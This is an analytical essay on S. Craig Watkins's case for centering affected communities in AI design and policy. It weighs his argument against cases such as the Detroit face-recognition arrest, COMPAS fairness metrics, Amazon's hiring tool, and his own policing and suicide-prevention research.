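# S. Craig Watkins's argument for centering affected communities in AI design and policy

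## What Watkins argues

S. Craig Watkins, a media scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that affected communities should help build and govern artificial intelligence. Affected communities are the people whose lives a system's decisions change, whether or not they use the system. They include job applicants rejected by a screening program and people arrested because a program matched their faces. Watkins mainly means Black and Latino people in the United States. He set out most of the argument in April 2024, in a conversation with the social work researcher Brené Brown on her podcast, Unlocking Us.

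Watkins is executive director of the IC² Institute, a research centre at the university, and a principal investigator of Good Systems, the university's programme on the ethics of AI, according to the institute's staff profile, *S. Craig Watkins*. MIT MLK Scholars' *S. Craig Watkins* lists him as a Martin Luther King visiting professor at MIT in 2021–22. His earlier work was on teenagers. For *The Digital Edge*, Watkins, Lombana-Bermudez and colleagues (2018) followed nineteen students, most of them Black or Latino, at a high school on the suburban fringe of Austin. They wrote that Black and Latino teenagers had taken up the mobile internet early, but partly because many had no reliable broadband at home, a combination they call the "mobile paradox". The students made videos and designed games after school. Their school had plenty of computers but few courses that taught students to do much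 with them.

That book contains an early, smaller version of the later argument. In 2010, a presidential council had reported that American pupils needed both preparation and inspiration to take up science and engineering. Watkins and colleagues answered that their students had the interest but lacked the classes, and that policy makers who met them would see the problem differently. McClain (2020), in *Angles of the Youth Digital Divide*, admired the book's attention to what the teenagers could do, but thought it gave too little weight to the constraints on teachers. That criticism is fair, though in his work on AI Watkins does make a point of talking to front-line staff, mainly in health care.

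On the podcast the argument comes out in pieces. Put in order (the numbering is not his), it has four premises:

1. AI systems that learn from past decisions repeat the inequality in those decisions, and scale it up.
2. That inequality is structural, while developers tend to treat it as the bias of individuals.
3. Developers often lack the knowledge to ask the right questions about it.
4. People who live with a problem, and people who work beside them, hold some of that knowledge.

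Watkins concludes that these people should take part from the start, so that developers build AI "with rather than for people".

### Past decisions and structural racism

Predictive policing, in which a police force uses software to decide where to send patrols, shows how the repetition works. Suppose a force has long concentrated on certain neighbourhoods. More officers there make more arrests, those arrests are recorded, and a program trained on the records sends officers back to the same streets. Watkins told Brown that a model meant to predict who will reoffend may actually predict who is most likely to be arrested.

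This premise is strongest when a model learns to predict people's decisions, such as arrests or hires. It is weaker for outcomes nobody decided, such as whether a tumour was malignant, although somebody still decided whom to test.

The claim that the inequality is structural needs more unpacking. Watkins (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Racial Justice*, a talk at MIT, asked what fairness could mean under structural racism. Brown recalled that the talk separated three kinds of racism:

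- **Interpersonal racism** occurs between people, as when a recruiter throws out a résumé because of the name on it.
- **Institutional racism** lies in the rules and habits of one organisation. A firm with a mostly white staff may fill its vacancies through staff referrals, for example, and shut out Black applicants without anyone disliking them.
- **Structural racism** is racial disadvantage that linked institutions produce together, and it can persist without anyone intending it.

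Watkins illustrates structural discrimination with an example that begins with housing. Where a family can live affects which school the children attend, which affects their chances of college and then employment. Discrimination in several other places has already shaped a résumé before an employer's software processes it. Removing the last recruiter's prejudice does not address that earlier discrimination. For the same reason, Watkins finds fairness metrics, the statistical conditions a model must meet across groups, too narrow.

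Watkins does not accuse developers of malice, and he told Brown that he knew of no study showing that the big technology companies had designed their systems to discriminate. He also said he did not know whether anyone could assemble a dataset, or even frame the right questions, to capture how housing, schooling, health and work affect one another. His colleagues at MIT limited their work to single domains. He said that "we won't get there with computation alone" in MIT News' *How artificial intelligence can help combat systemic racism*, a profile from his year at MIT.

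The admission that structural racism may be too complex to model is a little awkward for Watkins's case for centering affected communities, because adding residents to the design team would not make the problem simpler. Residents might still steer the team towards a smaller question or persuade it not to build the system at all.

### Who knows what to ask

Watkins's best example of missing knowledge is a large AI-based hiring company, which he does not name. Its chief executive had realised that racial bias was affecting who got jobs through the platform, but the company could not measure it because it had never asked applicants for their race or ethnicity. It could not compare how often Black and white applicants got interviews. Watkins discussed with the company how it might infer race from résumés, but this made people there uncomfortable, and they recognised that they would eventually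 have to invite applicants to declare it. The chief executive, who was not one of the founders, told Watkins that these issues had never come up when the founders built the platform.

This second-hand account of an anonymous company cannot show how common the failure is, but it illustrates why Watkins wants outsiders involved early. The founders did not discuss race, which left a gap in the data. Because of that gap, the people who later wanted to fix the problem could not see it.

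Watkins points out that decades of published research describe how referral networks and a preference for people like oneself distort hiring. A labour sociologist could have told the founders that. The story therefore supports involving people with domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the field in which a system will operate, at least as well as it supports involving rejected applicants. Watkins tends not to distinguish between the two. At one point he lists social scientists, humanists, designers and ethicists as the people who should be involved; at another he speaks of community stakeholders and of lived experience, the knowledge people have from living under the conditions in question. A developer could involve all the kinds of experts on the first list without meeting anyone the system had harmed.

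A better case for lived experience comes from city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, describes planners in Denver who saw local shopkeepers overcharging poor residents and assumed that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. For a project on suicide among young Black Americans, Watkins proposes an advisory board that includes community members, which he hopes will correct mistakes like the planners'.

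### The arrest

Watkins argues that bias can enter an AI system through its training data, through how a team defines a problem, and through how people use the finished system. His example of the last is a Black man whom police arrested on a false face-recognition match. When the man said that the suspect's photo obviously wasn't him, the police replied that the computer must have got it wrong. Watkins attributes the error to automation bias in the people who acted on the match, meaning that they deferred to the machine despite what they could see.

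Watkins does not name the man, but the details fit Robert Williams of Detroit, including the remark that gave *The Computer Got it Wrong*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its title. The ACLU helped to represent Williams, and its *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes how the mistake developed. Someone stole watches from a shop in 2018. Police sent a blurry still from the security video for a face-recognition search, which returned an expired driving-licence photo of Williams as a possible match. They put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same footage. A detective then applied for a warrant and left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak the evidence was. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for thirty hours.

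Watkins puts some of the blame on the software. He told Brown that early face-recognition systems made more errors on darker skin and on women, largely because of the images developers used to train them. But in the Detroit case, people were involved in every step after the search, and the contractor's judgement added nothing because it relied on the same picture that the software had matched wrongly. A community panel that reviewed only the training data would have missed those later steps.

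A lawsuit changed the practice. Under the 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a face-recognition result alone, or on a line-up that comes out of one, White reported in *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Such rules also have to be enforced. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit over another false match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The complaint alleges that the department's policy already treated matches as leads only. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

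### The quarrel with alignment

Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and the goals or values it is meant to serve. According to Watkins, people in the field would call a biased crime model misaligned because it has consequences that nobody intended and that offend the values of a democratic society. Watkins told Brown that he did not fully agree with this definition of the problem, citing Amazon's abandoned hiring tool. The tool favoured men, as Amazon historically had when it hired engineers, and in that sense, Watkins said, the model was "aligned quite neatly" with the company. He said much the same about how COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, matched judges' past decisions.

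The record on Amazon is more complicated than that. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that a team began work in 2014 on programs that would score applicants from one to five stars. The models were trained on résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers removed those penalties but could not be sure that the models would not develop others. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and by the end its results were close to random. So it had learned a bias from the mostly male applicant pool without learning to pick the people Amazon would have wanted, which made it a poor match even with the company's past hiring.

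A more basic objection is that the ordinary notion of alignment already covers this case, because alignment means matching intended goals rather than past conduct. One of Dastin's sources said that Amazon wanted an engine that would take a hundred résumés and return the best five. The tool failed to do that, and the company noticed and disbanded the team.

When Watkins spoke of "our values", Brown asked, "Who's the we?" She then suggested that whoever holds the most power defines what counts as aligned. Watkins agreed, and added that these people may not even be able to imagine an alternative, because they have so little contact with the communities that could describe it. On this view, the definition of alignment can stand, and the dispute is over whose intentions it includes.

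This version of the complaint is stronger, but face recognition in Detroit is a better example of it than Amazon's tool. Amazon's tool failed by the company's own standards, so the question of whose intentions counted didn't arise. In Detroit, White reported, Williams told reporters after the settlement that he was pleased with the new safeguards but would rather the police gave up the technology altogether. Even if the system never erred and police used it exactly as the new rules require, it would match the city's intentions completely but still not match his.

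### Knowledge and entitlement

Two arguments can support the demand that affected communities take part in AI design and policy. The knowledge argument is that these communities know something developers need, so systems will work better if they take part. The entitlement argument is that people harmed by a decision have a right to a say in it, whether or not they know anything useful.

The entitlement argument does not depend on the knowledge argument. If a thorough survey and a well-read sociologist could tell a company everything its rejected applicants know, the knowledge argument would give no further reason to invite the applicants, but the entitlement argument would be as strong as before.

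Nearly everything Watkins told Brown belongs to the knowledge argument. He said outside advisers can tell a team whether a dataset is appropriate and give it a different view of what its model can and cannot do. He also said founders who overlook racial bias "diminish the quality and performance" of what they build. A company could accept these reasons purely because it wants a better product. Watkins (2021), in *Designing AI for Racial Equity*, proposed a more ambitious aim, that developers deliberately seek to eliminate the effects of structural racism. But that is a standard for results, which experts could in principle meet without giving anyone else a vote.

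Watkins comes closest to describing an entitlement for users when he talks about data. He told MIT News that users of a mental health tool then in development must have "complete control over how their data is shared and used". They would not have to be well informed to have that control. However, it covers only their own records, not whether a clinic should adopt the tool.

To conclude from Watkins's premises that affected communities should have authority over policy, a defender has to add at least three things, none of which Watkins argues for on the podcast. The first is what political theorists call the all-affected principle, the moral claim that people whose lives a decision seriously affects are entitled to share in making it. The second is a reason to think that elected bodies do not already give them that share. Arnstein reports that Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Adam Walinsky disagreed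 on this point. Moynihan held that city councils represent the community. Walinsky answered with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York, which had 450,000 people and one high school, and had received no urban renewal money in the programme's first fifteen years. The third is an account of who may speak for a community. Arnstein concedes that poor neighbourhoods contain rival interests, and she cites a government study of one federal programme which found that most of the residents who took part were upwardly mobile and few were young or very poor.

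### How much say

Participation can mean anything from filling in a questionnaire to running the programme. Arnstein, who wrote about federal anti-poverty schemes, ranked these forms on an eight-rung ladder by how much power citizens have over the outcome. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win support or to "cure" the participants. On the third, they inform people without listening. The remaining five rungs correspond roughly to four levels that matter for participation in AI. Most of the examples come from Model Cities, a programme for run-down neighbourhoods.

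| Level | Arnstein's rung | What participants can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Consultation | Give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | New Haven officials asked 300 residents for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic |
| Advising | Placation | Recommend, while officials keep the right to decide | Residents' advisory committees in most Model Cities programmes |
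| Co-designing | Partnership | Share planning and decisions under rules that neither side can change alone | Philadelphia residents held five of eleven seats and could hold up a plan until officials settled differences with them |
| Deciding | Delegated power; citizen control | Hold the majority, or manage the programme | New Haven residents later held eleven of 21 seats and controlled $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant |

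For a hiring tool, consultation might mean surveying applicants, and an advisory role might mean a panel that comments on the data. In co-design, applicants' representatives would help choose what the tool measures. Giving them decision-making power would include letting them switch the tool off.

Watkins's phrase "with rather than for" sounds like co-design, but his description of advisers who give feedback on a dataset sounds like advising, which Arnstein classes as tokenism. Her verdict is harsh if the aim is knowledge, since the Denver residents changed the plan merely by being heard. But the planners in Denver were willing to listen. In Providence, Rhode Island, Black residents noticed that a plan for six small playgrounds put four of them in the white part of the neighbourhood. An official replied with a long technical explanation that most of the residents could not follow, and they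 endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that fairer options existed. The residents had found the problem but could not get the plan changed. So even someone who cares only about better systems has a reason to give communities some power, at least enough to stop developers from hearing an objection and ignoring it. Watkins does not argue for this in the interview, but it is consistent with his premises.

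## Why Watkins finds technical fairness too narrow

Developers have mostly answered complaints about biased AI with definitions of fairness that they can build into a model or use to check it. Watkins told Brown that these were good first efforts but would probably be largely ineffective in the long run, because the definitions treat discrimination as something individuals do.

The simplest approach is the race-unaware model, from which developers remove race and every explicit marker of it. A race-aware model uses race, or accounts for it, to detect or correct unequal results. Fairness metrics compare a model's results across groups, so they need some record of who belongs to which group. For example, a score might flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. The score has equal false positive rates if, in each group, it wrongly flags the same share of the people who do not reoffend. It has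 equal predictive value if, in each group, the same share of the people it flags do reoffend. A score can pass one of these tests and badly fail the other, even though they sound equivalent.

### The COMPAS dispute

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, mainly to decide whom to jail before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters got the scores through a public records request and compared them with two years of records for 7,214 defendants. They counted any medium or high score as a flag.

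| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders whom COMPAS scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be flagged. The vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), rejected this. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the reporters' statistics did not account for base rates, the share of each group who reoffend. The company preferred to compare predictive value, which was similar for the two groups in ProPublica's own figures.

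*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the reporters' data that overstated the share of defendants who reoffended, at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but makes little difference to the false positive rates, so the main finding stands.

The two sides were measuring different things, and the measures diverge when base rates differ. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people, half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. In each group, a score flags 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags will reoffend.

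| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5% |

The score is equally good at catching reoffenders in both groups, and a flag means the same thing in both. Yet an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get one. The general relation is:

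false positive rate = share caught × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

The part of the formula before the base rate equals 0.3 for both groups. The odds of reoffending are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rates are 30% and 7.5%. To raise group B's rate to 30%, the developer would have to flag 240 of its members who would not reoffend, instead of 60. If the score still flagged the same 140 reoffenders, only 37% of the people flagged in group B would reoffend.

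Base rates do not directly account for the whole gap in false positive rates in Broward County. COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. If it had flagged 72% of both, with predictive values unchanged, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32%, still well below the 45% for Black defendants.

### Arrests and crimes

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute measured reoffending by arrests. ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them again within two years, and Northpointe's own validation study had counted arrests that were followed by a charge. Watkins's objection that a crime model may really predict who will be arrested, rather than who will commit a crime, therefore applies to both.

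Arrest data can create a further problem, beyond the conflict between metrics. For example, suppose two new groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who commit an offence. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhood heavily and arrest 100 of its offenders, but they arrest only 50 in the second group. If they arrest nobody who is innocent, an accurate predictor of arrest will give the first group an average risk of 10% and the second an average of 5%, although the true rate of offending is 20% in both.

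An auditor who has only the arrest records will find nothing wrong, because the model's predictions of 10% and 5% match the rates in the records. False positive rates do not help either, because offenders whom police missed are recorded as non-offenders. There are 100 of these people in the first group and 150 in the second, and if the model flags one of them, the auditor will count a correct prediction as an error. Comparing average scores would reveal that the first group's is double the second's, but the auditor would need another source, such as a survey that asks people about crimes they have suffered, to tell whether the difference came from offending or from policing.

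The example assumes equal offending, which nobody can verify from arrest records. The distortion should also be smaller for crimes that victims usually report than for those that police find by looking. But the general point is sound, and others make it too. In *Rethinking Fairness*, Weinberg (2022) surveys 58 critiques of technical fairness and reports the same complaint about models said to predict crime. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, treats re-arrest data as one of the most meaningful examples of a model reproducing the inequality in its records. Watkins's remark that COMPAS matched judges' past decisions needs a small correction, since a score that predicts arrests depends more on what police do than on what judges decide.

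Better records would not solve the whole problem. Weinberg cites an argument by Green and Hu that using even accurate predictions would punish Black defendants for having grown up in conditions that lead to crime. This is close to Watkins's view of structural racism. The model would predict risk correctly, and the metrics would show this, but the injustice happened before anyone collected the data.

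### Race in X-rays

Watkins's evidence against race-unaware models comes from medicine. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The team used three large collections of chest X-rays, along with CT scans, mammograms and other images, and tested models on collections not used to train them. They measured accuracy as roughly the chance that a model rates a random patient of a given race as more likely to be of that race than a random patient of another race, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

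The researchers then looked for what allowed the models to identify race. Predictions from body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and those from diagnoses scored no more than 0.61. Age, sex, diagnosis and build together gave a score of only about 0.65. When the team removed bone-density information from chest X-rays, models still identified Black patients with a score of about 0.95. Models usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They did better than chance even on images of four pixels by four, although blurring lowered the score to between 0.64 and 0.72.

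The researchers mostly tested whether each of these indicators could explain the result, and found none that did. Watkins told Brown that they had stripped the images of all the indicators, which slightly overstates the finding, since some combination they did not test might still explain the result.

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) later trained models on heart ultrasound videos from two Californian medical centres. A model trained at one centre identified sex at the other with a score of 0.85, but scored only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. The team then changed the mix of ages and sexes in the training data, for example by making most of the white patients men and most of the others women. The score for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the mix. Duffy and colleagues suspect that models predict race from other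 traits that are unevenly spread between groups, and they warn against treating race as a distinct biological feature. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) reported that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

The objection to the race-unaware model holds despite the ultrasound results. If a model infers race from age and illness, those variables are proxies, meaning they carry information about race, and they stay in the data when the race column is deleted. The X-ray study does prove that deleting the label does not remove information about race.

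Gichoya and colleagues' finding that models can detect race in medical images does not prove that other models use that information. They trained their models to detect race, and a model trained to find pneumonia might not use it. Watkins moves too quickly from these images to models that predict loan defaults or graduation, though familiar proxies such as postcodes make his conclusion plausible in those fields. A model's ability to detect race also does not show that it performs worse for any racial group. Showing that requires comparing its errors by race. Gichoya and colleagues cite one such comparison, of models that had access only to chest X-rays. Those models would wrongly classify more Black and female patients as healthy than white and male ones.

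### Watkins's own formal model

Watkins still uses formal methods. With five others, he co-wrote *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (Han, Miller and colleagues, 2024). The paper divides policing into stages and tries to find where racial bias enters. An incident occurs, someone may report it (usually by calling 911), police may stop the person involved, and they may then take action, up to the use of force.

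Whether the person has committed a crime can affect each of these decisions, but the data do not record it. The paper therefore assumes that, among people in the same context (the social and economic conditions around an incident), race has no bearing on who commits a crime. It defines fairness in causal terms, using a criterion related to equal error rates. If two people are in the same context and are both guilty or both innocent, callers and police should treat them alike whatever race they appear to be.

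The authors cannot check that directly, so they test something that follows from it. For each police precinct they calculate:

disparity = chance that police act against a reported white person − chance that they act against a reported Black or Hispanic person

If callers and police are both fair, this should be zero. If it isn't, at least one of them is treating people unequally, though you can't tell which from the number alone.

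Han and colleagues applied the test to 19.5 million emergency calls and 34,009 stops in New York from 2018 to 2020, and to 2.2 million calls and 349,942 stops in New Orleans from 2014 to 2020. In New York, most of the significant disparities were against Black and Hispanic people, which the authors attributed to police actions. The results in Seattle were similar. In New Orleans, the disparities were against white people.

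The paper's explanation for New Orleans is that callers there over-report Black and Hispanic people. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose police act against 10% of reported people who are guilty and 1% of those who are innocent, regardless of race. If 80% of the white people whom callers report are guilty, police will act against 8.2% of them. If callers are quicker to report innocent Black people, so that only 40% of the Black people they report are guilty, police will act against 4.6%. The records would then suggest a bias against white people, even though the real bias was callers' bias against Black people.

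This is an ingenious result, but the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from millions of calls. The data give a person's race only if police made a stop, which happened in just 0.11% of calls in New York and about 6% in New Orleans. For the rest, Han and colleagues assumed that the racial mix matched that of stops for similar incidents in the same area, which they acknowledge is imperfect. The assumption fails if call-takers respond more readily when a caller mentions one race. The explanation for New Orleans also depends partly on a judgement that police there are unlikely to be biased against white people, which may well be right, though the data do not establish it.

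The analysis also leaves out stops that did not begin with a call, which were about 38% of the total in New York and 61% in New Orleans. Political Science Now's *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* describes a related gap in police records, which omit the people whom officers saw and chose not to investigate. If that choice is discriminatory, studies that rely on the records can badly underestimate the bias.

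### The case for metrics

Watkins's complaint is better understood as a warning against stopping at metrics than as a reason to do without them. He would presumably agree that nobody could detect the harms he describes without metrics. ProPublica needed false positive rates to make its case, and the hiring platform could not look for bias without data on race.

Another reply is that causal models can represent some of the structure that Watkins says the metrics miss. Han and colleagues show that a disparity in police action may begin with callers, which a simple comparison of outcomes would hide. But their method compares people within the same precinct. They got much the same results with far smaller areas, which make the comparison more precise but still limit it to people in the same area. If housing discrimination has concentrated Black families in precincts that police patrol heavily,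 the model takes this as given, so it could find perfect parity in every precinct of a segregated city. A larger model might include housing as another stage, though Watkins is unsure that anyone could assemble the data.

Opponents of race-aware design object instead that equal treatment forbids decisions based on race, whatever the purpose. Watson-Daniels sees this as a familiar diversion from a question about harm to Black patients to one about unfairness to white patients. That may describe how such arguments often go, but it does not answer the objection. A white job applicant rejected because of a race-based adjustment has a complaint that deserves a reply.

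A company that asks applicants for their race treats nobody differently if it keeps the answers away from the model and uses them only to compare results. Equalising error rates, however, often requires a separate cut-off for each group, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to set such cut-offs for hiring test scores. A developer who finds a disparity can instead look for a better question or drop a misleading variable for everyone.

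Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face produces a markedly worse result for one group. The law on it has moved away from Watkins's position. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue, but they can expect little help from the federal government.

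In Watkins's state, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Since the harm Watkins describes is unintended, the founders of the hiring platform would probably not violate this provision.

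### Better data or different people

Most of these failures of the metrics have a more direct remedy than community involvement. Correcting for misleading arrest records requires a second source of data and a criminologist who knows why the first one misleads. Detecting hidden proxies requires records of race and a comparison of errors. Han and colleagues propose to repair the weakest part of their study with recordings of 911 calls. Residents might well help with any of this, by pointing out which streets police patrol or what people call 911 about. But so far this only supports including a wider range of expertise, and Watson-Daniels cautions that lived experience of racism is not the same as training in the study of it.

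More data cannot settle the conflict between false positive rates and predictive value. Someone has to decide whether it is worse to jail people who would have done no harm or to release people who go on to harm others. Someone also has to decide what the tool is for. Weinberg cites Green's argument that COMPAS leans towards incarceration because researchers have measured the effects of incarceration far more rigorously than those of the alternatives. A vendor has no special claim to make these choices. Affected communities could make them, but so could a legislature or a court, and choosing among them requires a non-mathematical argument about who is entitled to decide.

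It would also be unclear whom to invite. If Han and colleagues are right about New Orleans, the bias there came from members of the public, and both the people who phone the police and the people they report could claim to speak for the neighbourhood.

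## What community involvement has meant in practice

In their own projects, Watkins and his colleagues have mostly invited professionals who work with affected communities, such as nurses and city officials, and less often members of those communities. How much influence these participants had depends on when they took part and what they could decide. The best evidence of that influence is what changed because of their involvement.

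### Suicide among Black youth

Between 2010 and 2023, the suicide rate among young Black Americans rose from 4.86 to 10.21 per 100,000, a faster increase than in any other racial or ethnic group, according to *Suicide Risk and Protective Factors Among Medicaid-Enrolled Black Youth*. Watkins joined a team from the University of Texas and Cornell that won a National Institutes of Health grant to use AI to study the problem. The grant was worth $998,739, according to UT Austin School of Information's *Use AI ML to Address the Crisis of Black Youth Suicide*. The team planned to build language models (AI systems that process text) to find risk factors in thousands of official reports on violent deaths.

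The plan followed Watkins's argument closely. Researchers have usually built such models first and shown them to community groups afterwards, according to the Moody College of Communication's March 2024 announcement, *UT Austin, Cornell researchers developing AI interventions to address suicide rates*. This team wanted stakeholders to help choose the questions from the beginning. Larry Wallace, a co-founder of the Black Men's Health Clinic, was to join an advisory board, and two historically Black universities, Prairie View A&M and Tuskegee, were to collaborate. The slides for Watkins's talk in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Behavioral Health Care* list co-design and the autonomy of young people among the project's aims.

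The university's examples of community stakeholders, however, were health care professionals, hospitals and nonprofits. It did not mention young people or bereaved families. Its second reason for involving stakeholders was to build trust in the models and get "buy-in" from the groups that would rely on them. Seeking buy-in is compatible with listening to advice, but a board that advised against building the tool would have defeated that aim. Arnstein put meetings that officials hold to win support on the bottom rung of her ladder.

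The project's first results came from ordinary statistics rather than language models. *Analyzing Social Factors to Enhance Suicide Prevention Across Population Groups* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Watkins co-authored, compared how often various circumstances appeared in different groups' records. It covered 172,629 suicides from 2014 to 2020, including those of 2,664 Black people aged 10 to 24. Among young people who died, the odds of a recorded eviction or loss of home were 1.5 times as high for Black people as for white people, and the odds that a crime was in progress were 3.3 times as high. The odds of a temporary living situation were five times as high, but that estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 15.8). Young Black people were also less likely to have sought mental health treatment.

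These findings need the same caution that Watkins urges about arrest records. Coroners, medical examiners and police write the reports, often relying on what friends and family tell them. The database frequently codes missing information as "no", so a teenager whose treatment nobody mentioned counts as untreated. Mezuk, Kalesnikava and colleagues (2021), in *Not discussed*, had already warned that the written accounts in this database may be biased in what they include. Bereaved parents could have told the team much about what such reports leave out.

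Xu and colleagues do not attribute any of their choices to the advisory board, and their acknowledgment lists only funders. The timing may explain this. They consulted some of their online sources in July and August 2023, so the analysis was probably under way months before the university announced that Wallace would join the board. One partner university, Tuskegee, did contribute to the work, since one author, David Hodge, is at its bioethics centre.

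The language models came in a later paper, which NIH money also supported but which Watkins did not co-write. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants*, split the task into three steps:

1. A model picks out the sentences in a death report that seem relevant to a given factor, such as eviction.
2. A second model checks whether each sentence really is relevant.
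3. A model reads the remaining sentences and decides whether the factor arose in the two weeks before the death.

The second step raised the accuracy of the selected sentences from 59.3% to 73.1%. Six experts then labelled a small set of reports, first unaided and a day later with the relevant sentences highlighted. Their accuracy hardly changed (82% and 83%), but they saved about a minute per report. Some of that saving may have come from practice, as they had already seen the reports.

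Wang and colleagues most needed outside advice on which factors to look for in this study. They chose 18 of the more than 600 in the database, based on how often they occurred and what earlier research had found. The list includes job problems, school problems and exposure to disaster, but not racial discrimination or difficulty getting care. A board might well have asked for both, although a model could detect them only where coroners had recorded them.

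About 88% of the people in the data were white, and Wang and colleagues left it to future research to test whether the tool works equally well for different groups. No board was needed to spot this gap. A project about Black youth should have run that test early, and an ordinary fairness metric would have been enough.

Academic papers can leave out informal advice, so the board may have had more influence than these two suggest. But no one can point to a design choice that came from the board. It is also unclear how long the grant lasted. The School of Information's page leaves the grant dates blank, and the 2025 paper's credit to the NIH programme does not establish that the grant was still running.

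Watkins's slides briefly describe another project, a chatbot for Postpartum Support International, an organisation that helps new parents. The chatbot was meant to recognise severe symptoms, direct people to emergency services staffed by humans, show empathy, and give no medical advice. Watkins lists the clinical, design and technical expertise that went into it. He also asks whose problem the chatbot is solving. New mothers would have been well placed to answer that, but they are not on his list. The slides do not report how the chatbot performed.

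### When professionals speak for a community

Safety-net practitioners treat patients who are poor, uninsured or far from other care. For *Integrating Health AI into safety-net and rural health care settings*, Kammer-Kerwick, Pogue and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 of these practitioners in Texas and interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers. Watkins was the study's principal investigator. The IC² Institute's *Health AI for Safety-Net Providers* describes the study as a response to the exclusion of diverse populations from AI design.

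About 48% of the practitioners trusted AI in health care, and 20% distrusted it. When the researchers asked how patients would react to AI tools in their care, 45% of the practitioners expected patients to be responsive and 30% expected the opposite. No patients answered the survey, so these last two figures reflect only practitioners' expectations.

Practitioners can reliably describe much of what happens in a clinic. They named language differences and poor access to technology as obstacles for patients, and they presumably see both every week. They are less reliable on what patients think, particularly if patients hide their doubts from them. Their interests can also differ from patients' interests. The benefit they named most often was less administrative work (39%), which helps staff but helps patients only if the time saved goes into care.

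A professional can often report a community's problems and sometimes predict its opinions, but cannot consent on its behalf. The survey is a reasonable start if the purpose of participation is to gather knowledge that developers lack, since they tend to overlook safety-net staff as well as their patients. It does very little to meet the argument that affected people are entitled to participate, because the patients didn't choose these practitioners or have any say in what the practitioners said to the researchers.

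Kammer-Kerwick and colleagues recommend engaging patients themselves through regional research and pilots of AI tools, which would bring patients in at the adoption stage, after someone else had chosen the problem. They could have started with patients. The Center for Care Innovations' *What Patients Think About AI in Health Care* advertises a discussion of focus groups in California that explored how people with low incomes see the use of AI in their care.

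A study of city government raises the same difficulty. For *Data and Technology for Equitable Public Administration*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025), again including Watkins, interviewed 36 employees from ten departments of a large, unnamed American city, but no residents. The employees described disagreements over what equity meant and a lack of formal responsibility for pursuing it. They also discussed what data they needed and what technology they would accept.

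City employees have one claim to speak for residents that nurses lack, because they work for an elected government, but they also run the services that residents might want to complain about. They may also have felt some pressure, because the city's Equity Office, which assesses each department's record on race, helped to recruit people for the first round of interviews and asked to sit in. Zhang and colleagues realised that this might have affected the answers, so they sensibly contacted past participants directly for the second round.

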